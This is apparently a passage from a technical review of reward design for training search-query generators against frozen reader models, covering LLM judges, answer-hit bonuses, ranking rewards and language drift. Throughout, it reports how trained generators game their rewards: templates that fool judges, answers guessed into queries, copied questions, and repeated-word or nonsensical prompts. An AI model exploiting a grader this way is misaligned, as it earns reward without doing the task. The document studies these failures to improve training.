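Wan and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter agent that searched the live web and gave its own answers. Replacing an F1 reward with a yes-or-no verdict from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a fairly cheap model, improved the agent substantially. The new reward, together with changes to the algorithm, training data and error handling, raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 71.1% on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks.

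The evaluation also used a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a stronger model from the same family. The two judges agreed on 97.62% of answers. This shows that the cheaper judge used in training was a good substitute for the stronger one, but it doesn't rule out shared mistakes. If both accepted the same kind of bad answer, the agent could learn to produce it and its test score would rise. Two checks make a large effect of this kind less likely. Wan and colleagues inspected 100 of the evaluation judge's verdicts and found strong agreement with their own. They also trained with GPT-5 Nano, a judge from a different company, and saw no clear difference in performance.

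A judge must grade every attempt, which would double the 32,000 model calls in Asawa and colleagues' example. But the judge can be much smaller than the reader, because comparing a short answer with a reference is easier than answering the question.

### How generators fool judges

Judging is harder when there is no short answer to compare. In *Debate as Reward*, the judge compared proposed scientific ideas with the abstracts of real papers and wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. That reasoning step allowed an empty template to get full marks, because the judge treated the placeholder as a gap and filled in the missing idea itself. It took the idea from the reference abstract, which should have made its verdicts more reliable.

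The generator also scored well with ideas that were very long, vague, or full of specific but irrelevant detail. Changing the scoring method often replaced one exploit with another. For example, a checklist that required a proposal to cover at least 80% of the paper's main elements let the generator gain reward from partial matches.

The researchers compared judges on 177 examples that seven experts had labelled. The two most relevant measures are precision, the share of accepted ideas that were real matches, and recall, the share of real matches that the judge accepted.

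| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one call | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In the last system, two copies of a model debate the match and a third gives the verdict. They are told not to invent an idea when the proposal is only a placeholder. This system missed 70% of the real matches but accepted no false ones. The researchers preferred this trade-off because a missed match slows learning, whereas a false one teaches the generator something wrong.

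The single judge's precision of 0.85 would fall if fewer of the proposals were good. The reported accuracy implies that about 31% of the labelled examples were real matches and that the judge accepted roughly 4% of the bad ones. Early in training, good proposals may be much rarer. If only 1% were good and the judge's error rates stayed the same, nearly nine in ten of its rewards would go to bad proposals, and the generator would learn mostly from those mistakes.

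For the same reason, the three-model judge's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks. The test included only about 120 bad proposals, so a judge that wrongly accepts 2% of bad proposals in general could still have made no errors on it. The researchers also used these examples repeatedly to choose among more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions, which tends to make the score higher than it would be on new examples.

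These error rates come from a difficult judging task, and a judge that compares a name with a reference should make far fewer errors. A frozen reader also adds some protection, since the judge normally sees the reader's answer and not the generator's text. In the retrieval channel, the generator would have to find documents that happen to make the reader write something misleading, while in the context channel it could simply tell the reader what to write. If the reader replied "the sorcerer described in the clue", a judge that has the reference might interpret this as "Doctor Strange" and mark it correct. Extracting a definite answer before the judge sees the reference, and scoring the attempt as zero if there isn't one, would help prevent this.

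### Choosing a score

The choice depends mainly on how many ways there are to phrase a correct answer, and on whether the generator can influence the phrasing.

| Type of answer | Retrieval channel | Context or dialogue channel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or a number | EM, comparing numbers by value | The same |
| A name or short phrase | EM with a list of accepted variants; F1 or a judge if exact matches are rare | EM with a list of accepted variants; a judge if exact matches are rare |
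| A date | EM after conversion to a standard format | The same |
| An explanation or other free text | Judge with a reference | Judge with a reference, plus checks for empty or evasive answers |

In the retrieval channel, the main danger is that the score rejects correct answers. In *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues), an EM reward would have been zero for about two-thirds of the untuned reader's answers that the lenient measure accepted. F1 is a reasonable compromise here because the generator cannot prompt the reader to hedge, although wrong answers that share words with the reference still add noise. A fixed instruction to the reader, such as "reply with the name only", may solve much of the problem with less compute than a judge.

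In the context and dialogue channels, the generator has less to gain by asking for a single short answer if the same instruction is already in the reader's standard prompt. A rise in EM is then more likely to come from better information. F1 and containment are riskier in these channels because the generator can ask for several answers at once. For the same reason, a judge needs an explicit rule that an answer naming two candidates is wrong.

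## What happens when the reward checks whether the answer appears in the retrieved text?

A reward based only on the reader's answer gives a good search no credit when the reader fails, however well it scores that answer. Designers therefore often add an answer-hit indicator, so that part of the reward depends on whether the answer appears in the retrieved text.

The term is most useful on hard questions. If the reader fails after every query in a group, an end-task reward gives GRPO no training signal, but the indicator can still distinguish queries that retrieved the answer from those that did not. The term also reduces noise, because a frozen reader sometimes fails even when given good evidence, and the generator cannot fix those failures. The check takes almost no labor or compute, because it needs neither annotated documents nor another model call.

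### What the weight favours

Let A be 1 if the reader answers correctly and 0 otherwise. Let H be +1 if the retrieved text contains the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't. With a weight w, the reward is:

R = A + w · H

The table shows this reward for three weights. The last column shows a different design, which adds a bonus of 0.1 for a hit only when the reader's answer is wrong.

| Answer string | Reader | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | Bonus only after a wrong answer |
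|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Right | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Present | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Absent | Right | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Absent | Wrong | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

If the weight on a hit is below 0.5, a right answer always scores more than a wrong one. If it is above 0.5, retrieving text that contains the answer string earns more than answering the question correctly. Ma and colleagues gave a hit and a perfect answer equal weight, which puts their reward exactly at 0.5.

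Even a low weight w can favour the worse of two queries. Suppose the first query finds the string 70% of the time and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. The second finds the string 90% of the time but leads to a correct answer only 50% of the time, perhaps because its pages are more confusing. The expected rewards are 0.6 + 0.4w and 0.5 + 0.8w, so the generator learns to prefer the second query once w exceeds 0.25.

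Whether a miss scores −1 or 0 matters little under GRPO, which uses only the differences between attempts' rewards. An indicator that runs from 0 to 1 with twice the weight produces the same differences as one that runs from −1 to 1. The choice does matter if malformed queries get a fixed score of 0, because with −1 for misses, a malformed query would score higher than a proper search that found nothing.

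### When the string is misleading

Common words in an answer produce accidental hits. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a multiple-choice question asks what would most concern community planners about a new car factory, and the answer is its effect on the environment. The search returned general introductions to community planning, which counted as a hit because they use the word "environment" several times.

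A short answer to an open question can also appear in text that doesn't answer it. One training example in *DeepRetrieval*, by Jiang and colleagues, asks for the number of the Star Trek film *The Wrath of Khan* and accepts "II", "2" or "two". Most reasonably long pages contain at least one of these. Another example asks which player led the Broncos with 105 receptions, and the accepted answers include "Thomas" alone. Yes/no questions are worse, because "no" occurs in almost any long text and a page that proves the answer is "yes" may never use the word.

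The opposite error is missing a good page because the answer is worded differently there, such as "Dr Strange" instead of "Doctor Strange". Accepting more names for each answer reduces these misses, but every short name, like "Thomas", adds accidental matches.

A passage can also contain the right word and be on the right subject without answering the question. One question in *DeepRetrieval* asks for another term for a pivot mounting, and the answer is "trunnion". The first retrieved passage to contain that word is about hydraulic cylinders and lists clevises, trunnion mounts and spherical bearings as common types of pivot mount. A reader who did not already know the answer could not tell which of the three was correct.

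When a question combines several facts, the retrieved text can also contain the answer without the evidence that connects it to the question. One question in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) asks which dynasty the father of the Burmese monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. One search found that the monarch was Naratheinkha and that a king called Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. The indicator still gives full credit because the answer string is present.

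### Guessing the answer in the query

A generator that puts a guessed answer in its query can raise its hit rate even if many of its guesses are wrong. Suppose an ordinary query produces a hit 60% of the time. The generator guesses correctly 70% of the time, and a query containing the guess produces a hit in 95% of cases when the guess is right and 20% when it is wrong. Guessing then raises the hit rate to 72.5%, so training will encourage it. But on the 30% of questions where the guess is wrong, the reader receives pages about the wrong answer. A large reader that would have recognised the sorcerer without any retrieved text may now be given several pages about Doctor Doom.

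Guessing the answer is sometimes reasonable, because a good guess can lead to a page that confirms it, and people search this way too. But the hit rate then partly measures what the generator remembers, and the method will help least with obscure or recent facts, where retrieval is most needed.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, studied the effect in models not trained for search. The models checked factual claims by writing an imaginary document about each claim and adding it to the query. Across seven models, three test sets and two ways of using the document, between 27.6% and 83.5% of these documents contained a sentence that followed from the annotated evidence the search was supposed to find.

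These cases accounted for much of the success. On the FEVER test set, a keyword search with the original claim found 31% of the annotated evidence in its top five results. Adding a document written by GPT-4o mini to the claim raised this to 36.4%. The figure was 40.5% for claims where the document already contained evidence and 23.8% for the rest. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the method helps consistently only when the model has already learned the evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 31% baseline covers all claims. Claims about things the model has not learned are probably harder to search for anyway, so the 23.8% does not prove that the added text failed to help them.

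*DeepRetrieval* trains a generator with 3 billion parameters. Its reward is a graded version of the answer-hit indicator that depends on the rank of the first passage containing the answer. The reward is 5 points for a rank in the top 5 and 4 for the top 20, then falls in steps to 0.1 for the top 3,000 and −3.5 beyond that. Jiang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find queries containing a correct answer that the generator could not have taken from the question. They then deleted the answer from these queries and ran the search again.

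| Test set | Queries containing the answer | Top result contains the answer: original question | Top result contains the answer: trained generator | Effect of deleting the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 22.1% | 21.9% | 35.5% | Results stay fairly strong |
| TriviaQA | 41.5% | 48.2% | 58.4% | Results fall sharply |
| SQuAD | 4.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% | Little change |

An appendix to the same paper gives higher rates of 33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5%, but the order is the same. The generator guessed most on trivia, where a language model is likely to know the answer, and least on SQuAD, whose questions often concern details of a particular passage. We would expect this pattern from the reward. On TriviaQA, most of the improvement came from the generator's memory.

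The analysis probably understates how often the generator guesses. It counts only guesses that match the reference answer, so a query containing the wrong guess "Doctor Doom" would count as free of guesses. Wrong guesses are the most likely to mislead a reader, but *DeepRetrieval* did not include one.

A generator that searches several times has a safer source of answer words in the pages it has already found. The agent in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* learned to use this source from a retrieval reward alone. It first clarifies the question, then writes an imaginary document using names and terms from the passages its earlier searches returned. On a set of conversations that often change topic, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the relevant passage) was 41.4 out of 100, compared with 34.3 for a version limited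 to a single rewrite.

### Rewarding the position of the right document

Accidental matches disappear if annotators have marked which documents are relevant, since the reward can then depend on those documents instead of a string. The usual measure is NDCG, which gives more credit to relevant documents near the top of the results. When a question has one relevant document, at rank r, the score is:

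NDCG@k = 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r ≤ k, otherwise 0

With a small k, most queries score zero, and the generator cannot learn that moving the document from rank 500 to rank 50 was progress. *DeepRetrieval* deals with this by setting k to 3,000 during training. The conversational rewriter uses a separate scale that covers the top 100 results and reserves half its range for the top 10:

| Rank of the relevant document | NDCG@10 | NDCG@3000 | Conversational rewriter's reward |
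|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.18 | about 0.56 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

A reader usually receives only a few documents, so a query can earn credit for retrieving the answer at rank 50 even though the reader never receives that document. This credit is still useful early in training, when few queries retrieve the answer in the top ten.

A ranking reward can also teach a generator to copy the question. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced earlier rewriting methods in *SAGE*, the generators tended to return the original question unchanged. The retriever already ranked documents well for the original questions, and even sensible rewrites often lowered the score, so copying was safer. The scores may have dropped because the retriever had been trained on the same benchmarks and was sensitive to phrasing. Training stalls once every attempt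 in a group is a copy.

Their version of *DeepRetrieval* shows the result. On a medical test set it scored 0.3676 on NDCG@10, against 0.3677 for the original questions. For their own system, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of discouraging or allowing copies on HotpotQA, where the original questions scored 0.663:

| Training condition | NDCG@10 | Share of questions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows the question to stay unchanged | 0.671 | 50.9% |
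| Prompt encourages new wordings | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same prompt, with a penalty of 0.02 for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

Copying the question, which Wang and colleagues call reward hacking, is closer to ending exploration too early. The reward scores a copied question correctly, and sometimes that question is the best query available, which may be why the penalty for copying slightly lowered the score. The improvement from a different prompt shows that better queries existed and that the generator had stopped exploring before it found them.

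**Learning one retriever's habits.** The reward also depends on the retriever used in training. The four retriever-specific rewriters that gave such uneven results on image documents show this on text as well. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents*, tested them on three text retrievers: a lexical one that matches words, a semantic one that compares meanings, and a hybrid that merges the two rankings. All four rewriters had started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, which appears below as the untrained rewriter. The NDCG@3 scores, out of 100, were:

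| Query | Lexical | Semantic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 72.90 | 74.09 | 81.93 |
| Untrained rewriter | 20.01 | 25.56 | 26.99 |
| Trained on lexical | 79.66 | 56.43 | 72.39 |
| Trained on semantic | 10.28 | 71.02 | 65.45 |
| Trained on hybrid | 74.61 | 72.76 | 81.20 |
| Trained on image documents | 21.44 | 27.92 | 27.07 |

The rewriter trained on the semantic retriever scored 10.28 on the lexical one, far below the original question's score and about half the untrained model's, which is strong evidence that it had specialised. The rewriter trained on image documents also did badly on all three text retrievers, but its scores were close to the untrained model's, so training had failed to improve a model that was already weak on them. On the semantic and hybrid retrievers, no rewriter beat the original question, not even the one trained on that retriever.

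The hybrid rewriter is the exception. It improved on the original question with the lexical retriever, and with the semantic retriever it did better than the rewriter trained on that retriever. Training on a mixture of search methods may therefore be a simple way to protect against specialisation. Training with a single retriever doesn't always cause specialisation, though. The conversational rewriter was trained with keyword search and remained effective with retrievers that compare meanings.

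### Does adding a retrieval reward improve the answers?

The most direct test of an answer-hit bonus found little benefit. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained agents that search and answer with the same weights. The agents earned an extra 0.1 when their final answer was wrong but the retrieved text contained the right one. Average exact match over seven test sets was:

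| Model and algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Only the 4.9-point drop is large; the other differences could easily be variation between training runs. Larger bonuses lowered the scores further. Jin and colleagues conclude that the agent already learns to write good queries from the outcome reward. The bonus also narrows the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter agents received 0.4 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and retrieving text that contained the right answer raised this to 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

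*InfoAgent* (2025) gave a similar bonus to failed attempts that had found relevant people, places or other entities, but capped it so that only a correct answer could earn the top score. Its developers likewise suggest that the correctness reward was enough to teach most of the necessary skills, because their training questions were fairly simple.

More informative retrieval rewards have done better, though not consistently. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on 14,000 questions with annotated supporting passages. They compared answer matching with evidence coverage, the share of required facts whose supporting passages the agent has found. In the Burmese example, coverage is two out of three. Rewarded only for the F1 of its final answer, the agent averaged 51.25 on seven test sets. Adding answer matching to the reward raised this average by less than 1.6 points, and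 adding coverage raised it to 52.64.

The best result, 54.34, came from applying the coverage credit only to the words of the query that found the new evidence, instead of to everything the agent wrote. Answer matching also worked better this way, and on HotpotQA it scored slightly higher than coverage, 59.13 against 58.91. Coverage scored higher on the other two large sets of multi-fact questions, 62.82 against 59.26 and 28.84 against 27.23. Each of these sets has only 512 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

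*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), a separate study with a nearly identical title, found a related weakness in string matching. It trained an agent in two stages, the first only for retrieving the answer. Rewarding the share of retrieved documents that contained the answer, instead of whether any did, helped on simple questions but hurt on multi-fact ones, probably because multi-fact questions also need documents about intermediate facts, and those often don't mention the final answer.

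Evidence from wider comparisons is mixed. *SmartSearch* (2026) reports significant gains from rewarding the quality of each query. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on three base models and found that the simplest outcome reward matched or outperformed the others in most settings. It also found that filling a gap in a widely used copy of Wikipedia improved results more than changing the training algorithm. If the collection lacks the answer, no query can retrieve it, and the generator is penalized for a failure it could not avoid.

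All these agents wrote their own answers, so their results may not carry over directly to a frozen reader. An agent in training can learn to ignore a page that merely mentions the answer, but a frozen reader cannot, so accidental hits do more harm. However, training also never reduces a frozen reader's mistakes, so a signal that bypasses them may be more useful. Huang and colleagues' results give some support to this second point. Their best agent found more of the required evidence than the agent trained on outcomes alone, but when the two had found similar amounts, they answered about equally well. The gain came from searching, which a generator with a frozen reader still controls.

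## Why does the generator's language drift away from ordinary text?

An end-task reward does not score the generator's wording, so nothing corrects the text when it departs from ordinary English. If odd wording gets better answers from a particular frozen model, training makes that wording more common.

The earliest clear case is Active Question Answering, the system that Buck and colleagues built in 2017 to reword quiz clues.

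### How questions turned into "What is name"

The system's reader was BiDAF, a neural network that takes a question and ten web search snippets and picks a run of words from the snippets as the answer. The snippets stayed the same whatever the generator wrote, so rewriting the question could change only which words BiDAF picked.

The generator's warm-up consisted of translating between languages and then paraphrasing English questions. Reinforcement learning then maximised this objective:

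E[R − B] + λ · H

R is the F1 score of BiDAF's answer, B is the average score for the question, and H is the entropy of the generator's word probabilities, which is high when many different words are likely. The weight λ was 0.001. Buck and colleagues added the entropy term because training often collapsed. In some runs, the generator learned to write the same meaningless question for every clue, which still earned some reward because BiDAF tends to pick a plausible answer even when the question is useless. The entropy term keeps the output varied without ensuring that it is readable, and the objective had no KL penalty to keep the generator near its starting point.

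A year later, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, examined what the generator had learned to write. One clue shows the change:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original clue | Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote "War and Peace" |
| Input to the generator, without common words | gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace |
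| Rewrite before reinforcement learning | Who influenced count wrote war? |
| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? |

The keyword-like input does not explain the odd language, because the generator turned the same kind of input into fairly fluent questions before reinforcement learning. Across about 12,000 questions, the changes were:

| | Input | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
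|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| Average number of times each word occurs | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| Texts that begin "What is name" | None | 9 | 99.8% |

The trained generator also put variants of words into 12.5% of its rewrites, and it sometimes invented forms such as "densey" for "dense". Buck and colleagues suspect that it settled on "What is name" because nearly all the answers are names of some kind. It also used the phrase when rewriting text unrelated to quizzes, turning an image caption about a man with a tennis racket into "what is name an average man make a tennis racket on a court?"

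### How much did the new language help?

The headline result of Active Question Answering is a gain of 11.4 F1 points, although the scores in the paper's results table differ by only 11.0. Most of that gain did not come from the new language. The full system wrote 20 rewrites of each clue, collected BiDAF's answers, and used another trained network to select one. Buck and colleagues also tested single rewrites, which separates the two effects. The F1 scores on the test questions were:

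| Source of the question | One question | Selection from 20 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Original clue | 34.6 | Not applicable |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| Generator after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 45.6 |

Asking BiDAF many versions of the question helped much more than asking it in a special language. A single rewrite from the trained generator beat the original clue by 2.2 points. Selecting among rewrites from the generator before reinforcement learning already gained 8.3 points, and reinforcement learning added another 2.7. Even a simple program that picked subsets of the clue's words reached 42.8 with its own selection network.

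Reinforcement learning improved single rewrites by 5.8 points over the warmed-up generator. Much of this gain probably came from fixing flaws in the early rewrites, which were fluent but short and often left out important words, such as "Gandhi" in the example above.

Some of the gain may also have come from shorter answers. One clue asks which state contains the Cleveland Peninsula. Given the original clue, BiDAF returned a passage of more than 100 words that began with "alaska", which scored an F1 of 0.02. The trained generator rewrote the clue as "What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state state?", and BiDAF returned just "alaska". BiDAF had already found the right place in the text, so the rewrite only changed where the answer stopped. The same thing happened with a clue about Julia Roberts. The context channel allows this kind of influence on wording, but a few examples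 cannot show how often it happened.

### Why repetition and invented words worked

BiDAF uses attention to compare each word of the question with each word of the snippets. When a question contains "peace" twice, a snippet with that word has two chances to match. BiDAF also represents each word partly by its letters, so "densey" still resembles "dense" and may match other related forms. Buck and colleagues offer this explanation because it fits BiDAF's design, but they did not test it, for instance by removing the letter-based part of BiDAF.

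Several of the changes resemble standard techniques in document search. One of these, tf-idf, gives each word t a weight:

weight(t) = tf(t) · log(N / df(t))

Here tf(t) is how often the word occurs, df(t) is the number of documents that contain it, and N is the total number of documents. Writing "peace" twice instead of once doubles its weight. The trained generator repeated words and also chose words that occur in fewer documents, which raises the second factor. Its preference for singular forms resembles stemming, in which a search engine reduces "wars" and "war" to the same root.

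This makes it hard to call the new language an exploit. A person who types keywords into a search engine does much the same, and the reward still required an answer that matched the reference. For someone who wants only correct answers from BiDAF, the language was a useful adaptation.

The first of two reasons for doubt is that a rewrite can earn the full reward after dropping the detail that identifies the answer. For a clue about the number 12 jersey that the Utah Jazz retired, BiDAF wrongly answered "karl malone". When a rewrite left out the number and repeated "jersey", BiDAF gave the correct answer, "john stockton". The rewrite no longer identifies a particular player, so the correct answer was luck, but in training the rewrite would have earned the same reward as a good question.

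The other reason is that the benefit depended on a weak reader. In *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018) trained ten generators on different parts of the same data and added a network that chose among the resulting answers. With BiDAF as the frozen reader, F1 rose from 34.6 to 49.0. With BERT, a much stronger reader, F1 was 69.1 with or without the rewrites.

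Always choosing the best candidate answer would have scored 75.4 with BERT. Nogueira and colleagues suspect that the rewrites and answers did not give the selection network enough information to tell good answers from bad ones. However, that score also benefits from lucky guesses, which increase with the number of candidates. The simplest explanation is that the rewrites mostly compensated for BiDAF's weaknesses, and BERT had fewer weaknesses.

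### Does a more fluent starting model help?

Chen, Yu and Wang (2021), in *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the rewrites readable by starting from a better language model. They kept BiDAF as the reader but replaced the generator with T5-base, a model of similar size pretrained on a large body of text. They warmed it up on paraphrases and on pairs of badly formed and well-formed questions.

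The new generator learned almost three times as fast as the older one. It reached an F1 of about 0.37 on held-out validation questions, while the older generator took nine days on one graphics processor to reach 0.38. Its rewrites were also more readable than the raw clues, according to a separate model that predicts how well-formed people would rate a question, from 0 to 1. The raw clues averaged 0.03 and the T5 rewrites averaged 0.11 after reinforcement learning, but 71% of those rewrites still received the lowest rating.

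Reinforcement learning lowered the ratings of both generators, though T5's fell less. When Chen and colleagues trained T5 for longer, its validation reward fell and the repetition came back. The training reward did not fall, which suggests that the generator was overfitting, or learning habits that worked only on the training questions. The text and the answers got worse together, so the drift in this case was not a useful adaptation to the reader.

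Chen and colleagues also tried two direct remedies on the older generator. A penalty for repeated words kept it from learning to earn the reward, perhaps because repetition was one of the main ways to earn it. The other remedy was a fluency bonus:

bonus = 1 / (1 + H)

Here H is the average negative log-probability of the words in the rewrite. The generator trained with this bonus came close to the original F1, but its rewrites could still be incoherent. This may be because the formula uses the generator's own probabilities, so a generator that is certain of its output gets a high bonus however strange the output is. For example, an opening that appears in 99.8% of rewrites would count as very fluent. A fixed model avoids this problem, which is one argument for measuring fluency against a reference policy, as a KL penalty does.

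**Fluent text can also be wrong.** One clue describes a 1909 Nobel Prize winner who failed the entrance exams at "univ bologna , italy". Before reinforcement learning, T5 turned this into a fluent question about how to prove that the winner had failed exams at the University of Bosnia and Herzegovina. After reinforcement learning, it kept the clue's wording and put "What" in front. The second question is less grammatical but much closer to the clue.

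Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off with a frozen reader that sorts requests at a financial company by purpose. Its accuracy was 60.1% on the original requests, 58.8% on fluent rewrites from the warmed-up T5, and 62.1% on the T5's rewrites after reinforcement learning.

Fluent rewriting can also harm retrieval. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) tested a language model that rewrote search queries without reinforcement learning. On 648 questions about finance, its rewrites made the results worse for 34.7% and better for 18.8%. One rewrite added "e-commerce platforms" to a question about personal finance, and others replaced everyday words found in the relevant documents with more formal ones. Some drift away from polished English is therefore desirable when the documents aren't written that way.

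### What changes when the reader is frozen?

Research on communicating agents has also found language drift, but in many of those systems both models were learning, which allows a kind of drift that cannot happen when the reader is frozen.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured this drift with a translation game. One model translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first model was rewarded when the second gave a high probability to the correct German sentence. During joint training, the German translations' BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English translations' score fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

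The English messages included runs such as "table table table". In one case, the two models had given the word "punk" a new meaning. The first model used it in 15 of 35 sentences whose reference contained "child", and the second could still translate them, although nothing in the training data linked the two words. A frozen reader cannot learn a new code like this, because training doesn't change how it responds to "punk".

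Lee and colleagues then added a reward for English to which a fixed language model assigned high probability. This raised the English score to between 21.6 and 25.1, but the messages could still lose details, such as the colour of a jacket. A further reward for matching a picture of the scene restored more of the meaning.

These results show why it helps to distinguish several types of drift, as the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) does. Structural drift is a loss of normal grammar, and semantic drift is a loss of literal meaning. Checks of grammar and accuracy can miss pragmatic drift, because a fluent and accurate message can still mean something different to the trained listener than to a person. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) gives an example from a game in which a speaker describes one of several pictures. Given human-written captions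 that were correct for the target picture, the trained listener chose the right picture 96% of the time and human listeners 88%. The speaker had learned which correct captions worked best for its partner.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to negotiate with a partner agent over books, hats and balls. They found that updating both agents made their language diverge from human language, so they froze the partner. They also made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

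The agent's language stayed usable, but its scores improved only against the frozen partner. Reinforcement learning raised its average score against that partner from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, while its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The share of negotiations with people that ended in agreement also fell, from 76.5% to 67.3%. Tougher bargaining could explain the worse results with people as well as a change in language could.

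Freezing the reader prevents the two models from developing a shared code, but the generator can still learn to produce unusual text that the reader already responds well to, as it did with BiDAF.

### Prompts that work but make no sense

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is the most extreme example of such a discovery. Its generator writes a single prompt of two or five tokens for a whole task, and the frozen reader receives that prompt with every input. One prompt it learned for switching restaurant reviews between negative and positive was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

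Across seven text classification datasets, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people. When Deng and colleagues restricted the generator to fluent text for the review task, it produced prompts such as "I love my life (". The prompts' average perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, fell from 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the content of the review also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4.

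Only a tiny fraction of possible prompts are ordinary English, which helps explain the drift. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts. The best of them must be at least as good as the best fluent one, and it is unlikely to be fluent unless fluency itself helps the frozen model a great deal. Requiring fluency probably reduces the reward most for very short prompts, because five ordinary words can say little, whereas a longer prompt has room for a clear instruction.

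Deng and colleagues found that nonsensical prompts learned with one model often kept much of their effect on others, including models of a different type, but those learned with large models lost much of their effect on small ones. They tested only fairly small models from before the era of chatbots, so these results may not hold for models trained to follow instructions.

Later work on prompt optimisation suggests that the basic problem remains. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that machine-optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and rare nouns, and that they produce internal activity in the reader clearly different from that produced by natural text. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that unreadable prompts result from an ill-posed problem, in which many different prompts can lead to the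 same answer.

### Do large pretrained models still drift?

Modern generators start from much stronger language models than the one in Active Question Answering. This should reduce drift, because a strong model rarely samples nonsense that training could then reinforce. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that drift has become less automatic but still happens. Most of this evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning and then answer with the same weights, so it applies only indirectly to a frozen reader.

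In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They compared reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct answer with supervised training on written solutions. To measure readability, they showed three other models parts of each solution without the problem and checked how often those models could predict the answer the solution was leading to.

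Sullivan and Koller found that Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even when they compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. They attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma could solve very few at the start and had to find new ways of working, which gave their language more opportunity to change.

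The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they cover only three models and one set of problems, and Qwen also differed from the other two models in its earlier training. If the explanation is right, a generator that learns an unfamiliar task will drift more than one that only has to improve its ordinary search queries.

The drift was also unpredictable, with each run apparently developing its own patterns. In both the Llama and Gemma families, models trained with different random seeds were less able to follow each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

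The drift is more striking in larger models. Sullivan and Koller cite the report on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025 that mixed English and Chinese. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced performance, so text that makes no sense to a person can still help the model that wrote it perform better.

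Sullivan and Koller also prove that a reward for correct answers sets no limit on drift. They define drift as the average KL divergence between human language, P, and the model's output, π:

drift(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

The proof constructs a model that writes the least human-like reasoning possible but still gives the best answer. Mixing more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, but the drift grows without limit. Supervised training limits the drift because the example texts keep the model close to them.

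The construction works because one model controls both the reasoning and the answer, so any nonsense can come before a correct answer. A generator with a frozen reader has less freedom to drift, since its text must still lead that reader to the answer, but the results with BiDAF and RLPrompt show that very strange text can do this.

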